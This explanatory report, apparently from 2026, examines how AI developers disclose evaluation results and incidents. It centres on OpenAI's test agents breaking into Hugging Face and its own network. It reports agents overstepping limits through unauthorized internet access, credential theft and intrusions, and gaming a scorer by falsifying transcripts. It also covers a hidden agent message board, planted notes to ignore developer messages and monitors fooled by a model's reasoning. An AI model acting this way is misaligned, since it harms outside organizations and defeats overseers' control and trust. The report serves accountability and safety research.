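OpenAI's result on the virology test shows how much can depend on the format of the questions. The test, made by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, consists of questions about fixing problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1, so a reader could reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at this work. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must select every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

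OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, so an expert might have spotted the problem, but it didn't explain that the easier format could hide progress. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. The early version of the test also had a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI had changed another test from multiple choice to open-ended answers, and Reed and colleagues praised the company for explaining that change very clearly.

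Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions, which Anthropic described as covering knowledge of biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, or whether a vague answer would have earned full marks. Publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped, and the other 32 could still have been used in later tests.

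### From scores to safety claims

A company that releases a model is claiming that the remaining risk is acceptable. To check that claim against the test scores, readers need to know which scores would have changed the company's conclusion. In 2025, the three developers mostly didn't disclose which scores would have done so.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model did well on one test, which was itself close to the limit of its usefulness, and matched or substantially beat the human experts on the others. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have put them in its high-risk category, but couldn't do so yet. It didn't explain how it reached this conclusion from those scores, which seem, on their face, to suggest that the models could already give such help.

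Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet help consistently or completely with the hardest stages of making a weapon. Google mentioned open-ended testing by experts but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests. It did not make clear whether it considered the model weaker than a human expert or safe even if it was stronger.

Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, which is more than the other two did. But it mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its decisions. It applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out dangerous abilities, but it didn't apply them to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. To support this, it repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Readers can learn little from that comparison about how dangerous Sonnet 4 is, since a model less capable than Opus 4 could still be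 dangerous.

The claims about hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research, a model that searches the web and writes reports, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles without internet access. OpenAI judged that its models weren't good enough at such puzzles to be dangerous, but didn't give a score that would count as dangerous. Anthropic said only that Opus 4 generally did better on three simulated networks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of them.

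The developers may have been right about all of these models. They have evidence they don't publish, and a judgment based on many kinds of evidence is hard to reduce to one passing score. OpenAI describes its published evaluations as "one part of our decision-making" about safety and deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it also uses outside testers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and reports their findings in its cards "where possible and relevant".

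These answers are reasonable, but they leave readers of a card unable to reconstruct the decision. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), which compares eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, makes the similar point that a company answers to the public through such documents even when the evidence that mattered most stays inside the company. A developer that weighs many kinds of evidence could still tell readers what evidence would have changed its decision. It could do so without revealing dangerous details, because STREAM gives credit for withheld material if a third party vouches for it.

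### When to publish, and who writes the cards

A system card published after the model's release can't help people decide whether to adopt the model on launch day. In early 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research weeks before publishing its system card. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also came out after the model. Until the cards came out, users had the models but not the test results, and couldn't tell whether the tests were unfinished or just not written up.

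Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out at the time that no law required such reports, according to the source titled *Open AI CEO Sam Altman*. But before a 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, OpenAI had described system cards as "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

In 2025, OpenAI responded to criticism of its safety work with a web page of test results that it promised to update after launch. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed separate cards for specialized models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, and addenda for updates, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra attached to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Addenda make it easier to document every release, but readers may have to read several documents to find out which tests the company ran on which version.

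David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026. In his three and a half years at the company, he helped draft the policy that sets its risk thresholds and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his resignation in the Atlantic essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

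Robinson's main complaint was that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that its approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he didn't blame his colleagues, whom he called capable people trying to make good decisions. As an example of the problem, he described a model in training that got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have stopped the model automatically, but it only alerted staff.

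His testimony is more about the company's culture than about how staff choose results for a card, and he was explaining why he had quit, so he had reason to stress what was wrong. But he knew the process about as well as anyone, and haste could explain many of the gaps in the cards without any intent to mislead. Careful elicitation, repeated runs, tests of the final version and recruiting human experts for comparison all take time. A team with a launch date may have to skip some of these, and each omission leaves readers with less evidence.

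OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". The reply doesn't specify how long the people who write the cards get to study the results before the model is released, which STREAM asks developers to report.

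## How incidents are found, counted and dated

A developer knows when it runs a test, but it may not learn of an incident until months later, if at all. The number of incidents it publishes therefore depends on how hard it looks and how much it tells, as well as on how its models behave:

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those published

Suppose developer A has 100 incidents in a year, detects 60% of them and publishes half of those, so readers see 30. Developer B has 200 incidents, detects 10% and publishes half of those, so readers see 10. B looks safer than A because it published a third as many incidents, even though it had twice as many.

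Readers could calculate the actual number of incidents by dividing the published count by the share of incidents detected and the share of those published, but they rarely know either. Even if they knew that B publishes half of what it finds, its 10 published incidents could mean 20 actual incidents if B detects all of them, or 200 if it detects 10%. Trends are just as hard to interpret. If A's incidents fall from 100 to 80 while better monitoring raises its detection rate to 90%, A will publish 36 incidents instead of 30, so it will look worse even though it has fewer incidents and detects a larger share of them.

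Readers are suspicious when a developer discloses nothing. This gives developers a reason to run tests, but less reason to look for incidents, because few readers blame a company for not having found any. A company that cares only about its reputation may therefore do best not to look for incidents.

### What a denominator adds

A count means more when readers know its denominator, the number of runs, users or hours it came from. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave one in its *Incident Report* in August 2026. AISI reported that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet during a hacking exercise. It had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and the actions came from 10 of those runs, or about 8%.

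AISI says it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the agent couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. The 8% therefore applies to difficult and sometimes faulty hacking tasks without the usual safeguards. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

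The rate also varied by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. The rates are about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had no cases in their combined 44 runs.

The overall rate is uncertain because there are so few cases. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 14%, but it assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Misbehavior in one run made misbehavior in another more likely, so the real uncertainty is larger than this interval.

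Readers also need to know what is being counted. AISI calls the whole affair one incident, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. A journalist could accurately report one incident, 10 bad runs or 19 bad actions. Anthropic treated four runs in which its model attacked the same company as one incident. Comparing AISI's 19 with another organization's three or four makes sense only after converting them to the same unit.

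Even rates for similar behavior can differ by a factor of thousands. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The cases involved six of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. AISI's rate for Mythos 5, one of the three models involved, is roughly 5,000 times higher.

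Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered several models and many tasks, and most of them probably never put Claude in a position where breaking into a real system would have seemed useful. When Anthropic later recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The low incident rate across the runs measures how often the company's testing went badly wrong, while the 80% rate measures how this model tends to act in one particular bad situation. A company trying to reassure readers, or a critic, could report only the rate that suited them without saying anything false.

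### How companies find incidents

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated to April, so evidence had been in the company's logs for up to three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic's detection rate for this kind of incident seems to have been close to zero until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

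On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its July search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

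A second search can help outsiders estimate what share of incidents the first one found. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Anthropic's wider search found four incidents, three of which the July search had already found, which suggests that the July search caught about three quarters of all incidents. Four incidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the staff who ran the second search already knew about all four.

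The method also assumes that the two searches don't fail for the same reasons. Both relied on AI to read the logs, and an AI reader can be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behavior in a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. If an incident misleads every AI reader in this way, repeated searches will all miss it, even if their results agree.

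OpenAI ran its own retrospective search after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, it went through 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), with AI flagging material for people to examine. That figure gives a sense of the effort, but readers can't use it to calculate how often something went wrong, because a petabyte might hold a few enormous tasks or millions of small ones.

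AISI found its incident much faster, within about three days of the first unsanctioned action. Its general security monitoring, not a system designed to watch the test, detected data leaving through Tor, a network used to disguise where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI might have found out later if the agent had used an ordinary connection. It is now checking its past tests for similar behavior.

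Outsiders depend even more on luck to find incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts must have been easier to spot on such a quiet site, and on a busy one they might have passed for ordinary spam.

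### Why the most open company can look worst

The share of incidents that companies publish matters as much as the share they detect, as METR's catalog of misbehaving agents demonstrates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, released in May, assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where they came from:

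| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic published 21 of the 24 incidents that came from public documents. Its models may behave worst, but it is at least as likely that Anthropic, like developer A, described more of its incidents in enough detail for METR to include them. Google and Meta published none of the 24, and readers can learn very little about their models from that.

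METR also had to be selective about the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests. For the catalog, it chose those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. The four companies had also given METR extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Only two of the incidents in the catalog came from private disclosures by companies, and readers can't tell which companies made them.

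No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. METR infers that routine monitoring, if companies applied it, could catch all 44. This is true of the listed incidents, but an incident in which an agent successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to be listed. METR acknowledges that there may be far more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

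### The delay before anyone hears

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached public and non-public files. OpenAI identified the incident in August, during its retrospective search. It told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the delay and the manner of notification.

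Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters on October 15 that the company contacts an affected organization immediately once it is confident that it has identified an incident. He conceded that it should have been "a lot faster" in this case. At least ten days, and possibly as many as 40, passed between the discovery and the email. OpenAI decides when it is confident, so the promise doesn't really limit how long an organization might wait to be told.

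Lehane added that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know as soon as the company does. Anthropic's experience suggests that these demands conflict. It published its first account six days after finding the three incidents and called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. In September it withdrew much of that explanation, saying that it had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the analysis. But the people whose systems Claude had entered needed to know about the intrusion in July, whatever the explanation. A company can send a short warning first and the analysis later.

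Anthropic was slower with a less serious case. On July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. A filter marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police as saying Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told them on October 7 and met them the next day. Anthropic said the model had been interacting with randomly selected websites during an automated test, which the company then stopped.

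ITmedia's Japanese article *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* says that Anthropic notified the police on October 8, after finishing its technical checks. A meeting that day may explain why this date differs from the police's. By the police's dates, 81 days passed between the tip and the notification, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for 72 of them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

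| Incident | Happened | Found | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | August | By September 9 |
| First three Claude break-ins | April or later | July 24 | July 27 |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |

In each of these cases, the longest delay was probably before anyone at the company knew about the incident. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can shorten only the delay after that point, so companies have to read their logs sooner to shorten the rest.

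Google's case was different because Google learned of the problem from Irregular, which warned it in late July. Google confirmed the intrusions by its Gemini model only after a press report, and slow detection can't explain the delay after that warning.

These delays also distort the record of when incidents happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, lists the Claude Opus 4.7 break-in under July 30, the day Anthropic disclosed it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in another public monitor, is dated September 1, though it places the events between April and July. A chart of incidents by month based on these dates would show a surge in late summer 2026, when companies were searching old logs. A chart based on event dates would instead make recent months look quiet until someone had searched the logs from those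 months.

### Who decides what to report

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the six incidents OpenAI published on September 16 go back to the previous October. Models uploaded files to public sites without asking, used an internal software repository as a message board, and sought credentials they had no permission to use. In another case, an unreleased model inserted instructions to ignore developer messages into 27 of its own working summaries.

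A count of 27 would be alarming out of 100 summaries but much less so out of ten million. OpenAI gave a rate for another of the six cases. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that about 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries contained notes to hide mistakes or invent missing data, and that the share for GPT-6 Astra was much smaller. Readers can therefore compare the two models on this one behavior.

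OpenAI's safety and alignment teams sort cases into the framework's three tracks. The first has a deadline of six business days, the second has a deadline of 12, and the third has none. Employees who want a case published but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision stays inside the company. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

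The deadlines wouldn't necessarily have helped Australia. OpenAI says the slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, and a break-in at a government portal is a good example. The company may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it doesn't promise to. The fixed deadlines therefore fit best in cases that happened entirely inside OpenAI, where a delay does outsiders the least harm.

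The six cases became reportable because of what they revealed about the models, whether or not anyone was harmed. This standard is broader than OpenAI's earlier practice, which left out the wiki episode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the episode also didn't fit neatly into the categories of an EU code that OpenAI had signed, because the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm. Researchers often use a wider definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "did or could have caused harm" to people, property or the environment. That definition includes near misses, but someone has to judge what could have happened.

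Anthropic also lowered its threshold for reporting incidents in the autumn. Its September search had looked for cases as serious as the four break-ins. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behavior, including the police tip, and said that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. A count of Anthropic's published incidents would jump in October, at least partly because of the lower threshold.

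The Trump administration described the same events more harshly. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement referring to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Officials also said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent many incidents of this kind, so a lower count next year would not by itself mean that Claude had become better behaved.

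The affected organizations also influence what the public learns. For findings from its retrospective search, OpenAI lets these organizations decide whether to be named. If they decline, it publishes a general account of what it found and did. Anthropic withheld names and gave less detail about each case in its October report, partly because the organizations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A hospital or small company that has just learned of a break-in may have good reason to want privacy, especially before it has fixed the weakness.

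When nobody names the affected organization, readers usually have only the developer's version. They may also count one event twice because they can't tell that two reports describe it. The Philadelphia police, who received the tip, published their own statement, so readers can compare the department's view with Anthropic's description of the tip as minor.

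## One incident in several accounts: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators all published accounts of the break-in within six weeks. The accounts differ on why it happened and on what OpenAI could have noticed beforehand.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, to measure what its models could do with some safeguards switched off. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many of them set up a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran commands on its servers, took credentials and copied private data. Most of these agents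 ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only for research, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Six weeks of accounts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that a swarm of AI agents had entered through a malicious dataset, spread through several clusters of servers over a weekend, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It offered no motive and didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without any. Both guesses were reasonable, but OpenAI was running the agents internally. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* aptly calls this account "the victim's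 view".

OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on July 21 in a statement it called preliminary. It described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they had broken in to get the answers from Hugging Face's database. It didn't say how many agents took part, or mention the message board or any earlier signs of trouble.

OpenAI also wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, which is true but leaves out a lot. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on July 19, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face, and it concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

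Hugging Face published a forensic timeline on July 27, according to the security company Elastic. Fortune (2026) reported that the analysis supported OpenAI's claim about the search for answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. His observations of what happened on Hugging Face's servers are valuable, but the agreement about motive is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had already published its explanation and was contributing to Hugging Face's analysis.

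OpenAI first disclosed the message board on August 5, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also said that agents had used such boards during training since May.

Two long reports followed on August 26. OpenAI's technical report is 38 pages long, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is 91 pages long. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The three had spent six days at OpenAI, on terms that let the company remove non-public information from their report.

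| Account | Period covered | Evidence | Number of agents | Stated motive | Earlier warning signs at OpenAI | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 and 27 | The intrusion, mostly one weekend | Its own logs, with over 17,000 events | No count on July 16 | None at first, then finding test answers | None on July 16 | On July 16, whose agents they were |
| OpenAI, July 21, and its talk on August 5 | The test and the break-in; the talk went back to May | Its own investigation | No count on July 21 | Finding test answers | None on July 21; message boards since May in the talk | On July 21, the message board and the events of May and June |
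| OpenAI, technical report, August 26 | April 20 to late July | Its own logs and transcripts | No total | Finding test answers | Late May, June 27, July 5 | Why staff let the test continue on June 27 |
| Wijk and colleagues, August 26 | Mostly July 7 to 13 | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, talks with nine researchers | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | Mainly learning how the scorer worked | June 26 and July 4–5, briefly | Training, OpenAI's response, most of the intrusion into its own network |

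### What the agents were after

The early accounts said the agents broke in to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them searched Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained its flag through the specified weakness. For many tasks, the flag couldn't be obtained that way.

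The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted the flag it had generated and received full marks without the break-in.

The motive affects what a developer should fix. If agents steal answers, the developer can store them more securely. That would do little to stop agents that already have an answer and are looking for ways to fake the evidence of how they got it.

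The evidence for the new motive is decent but not conclusive. An AI analyst examined the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They also warn that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's record to learn about the scorer.

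The order of events is more convincing, because agents that already had the flag had little reason to steal it. OpenAI accepted this point in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it wrote that most agents already had the correct flag and kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. But OpenAI explained in its technical report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Someone who read only the technical report, which is longer and seems more authoritative, would come away with the older explanation.

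The accounts also changed on whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules. In July, Fortune suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none did.

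OpenAI's blog post gives a more favorable impression. It quotes agents that refused to take part and argues that some ethical boundaries could remain active. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that refused, but they report that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI's examples are real, but readers who see only them will probably overestimate how often agents refused.

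That 90% applies only to agents that had found the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 or so attackers were no more than a few percent of the total. Most of the agents that found the board were stuck. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The break-in is good evidence about what these models do when they have a task they cannot solve, a lot of time and a way to reach each other, but much weaker evidence about how they behave on ordinary work.

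### What OpenAI knew beforehand

The technical report describes three months of warning signs before the break-in, although OpenAI found some only in hindsight. Readers of the July statement could easily have thought there were none. Agents first wrote a file to the shared software service on April 20, and on May 12 one left a note there asking others for a missing file. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

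On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents generated so much traffic that the service crashed, and on July 5 staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 11 the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

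OpenAI said the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. This is plausible in a large company, but OpenAI's own staff had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI hasn't said whether someone didn't pass the information on or didn't think it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signs, while OpenAI described them more mildly. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post that they "should have", which is closer to admitting fault. But the blog post mentions only the late May observation and omits the June 27 alert. The handling of that alert was arguably the worse failure, because staff had traced the activity to a particular test and advised against stopping it.

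### The intrusion into OpenAI's own network

The agents also attacked OpenAI. Between July 13 and 19, they gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached credentials for other internal systems. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk and colleagues had agreed to cover events only up to July 13, so they didn't examine this activity.

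Redwood's chief executive said that the omitted compromise was arguably more important than the part his colleague had investigated. There is a good case for this view, because a developer relies on its own systems to watch its agents and shut them down, and agents with administrator control might be able to interfere with both. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of what happened on its network. But CrowdStrike was working with OpenAI's lawyers, and the public has learned about its conclusions only from OpenAI.

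On July 28, OpenAI announced that "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." A month later, OpenAI disclosed in the technical report that a different internal model had regained administrator access to the software service on July 19. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, but its later training differed from Astra's and OpenAI never intended to release it. The July statement was accurate, but it covered only the attack on Hugging Face, and few readers would have known about the other attack.

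The investigators also didn't look into whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. Within weeks of their report, the public learned about the German wiki and the Australian Medicare portal.

### How far to trust the outside evidence

Wijk and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of their evidence at length. They started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, and together they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these.

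To find out what was still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six, and so estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages they could trace exactly could be from about 86% to 97%. The check doesn't cover other places where agents communicated, though the investigators think these held only a small minority of the messages.

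The extra transcripts changed the findings. Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. It was the name of an agent, and a later agent with nearly the same name had organized much of the work. They also hadn't realized that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, because an earlier search for deception had missed it. If they had published after the second visit, their independent report would have included neither of these facts.

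At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that the agents falsified. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript shows a different word. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. More careful forgeries would be harder to spot, so 7% is a minimum. The agents were developing the technique to fool the scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents meant to fool human readers.

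Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. This appears to contradict OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two groups may be describing different logs, or OpenAI may have meant attempts during training, but neither report resolves the question. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't address it.

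The most unusual weakness is that AI agents did most of the analysis, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Three people had delegated the work to these agents because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for them to read in six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages.

Wijk and colleagues caught some errors and expect that others remain. The AI analysts often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made its behavior look more innocent than it was. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

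These problems affect some findings much more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the board closely matches the number of transcripts the text search returned, and anyone with the data could repeat that search. The figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI analyst's judgment of what each agent was doing. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the least reliable, because it depends on the same model recognizing deception and reporting it honestly.

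### Two records or one

No one has good reason to doubt that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the two companies have different interests and their separate records agree. Hugging Face described the malicious dataset, the stolen credentials and the spread through its clusters five days before OpenAI said anything, and OpenAI later gave the same sequence from its own logs. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also seen the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

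OpenAI's description of the damage is also more detailed than Hugging Face's first account. OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A company has little reason to exaggerate the harm its agents did, so these figures are believable, although the true numbers could be higher.

Both analyses of the message board and the agents' motives rely on the same record. Wijk and colleagues worked from data that OpenAI gave them, and they relied on its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. Agreement between the two reports therefore suggests that both teams read the data in a similar way, but it doesn't show whether the data was complete. The reports also differ on some details. Both say that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on the morning of July 10, but OpenAI counts 14 of them and Wijk and colleagues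 count two.

Other claims rest on OpenAI's word alone, including its account of what its team saw in May and who knew about it, and its statement that the incident didn't affect customer data. OpenAI also reported that cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded it. This report about training may be the most important claim for preventing another incident, but the outside investigators had agreed not to examine it.

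OpenAI's admissions about May and June are easier to believe because they embarrass the company. Its claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in calls for more caution. OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve the system's ability to catch this kind of behavior. One would therefore expect the system to catch this incident, which is little evidence that it would catch a different one.

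### Corrections

OpenAI has updated its July 21 statement with dated notes at the top. In one, it clarified that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it never intended to release. It left the original text in place, which is good practice because readers can still see what the company said at the time. But that text still says the models broke in to obtain test solutions, and readers have to follow a link to learn that most of the agents already had the flag.

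Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure has no dated correction. It still describes the model behind the attack as unknown, so a reader who finds only that page won't learn that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

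## What the law makes developers report

OpenAI chose to publish its six misalignment reports in September 2026, and it set its own deadlines for later ones. Laws in California, the European Union and New York leave developers less choice, but they mostly require developers to report to a government office, which usually keeps the reports confidential.

### Who must report what

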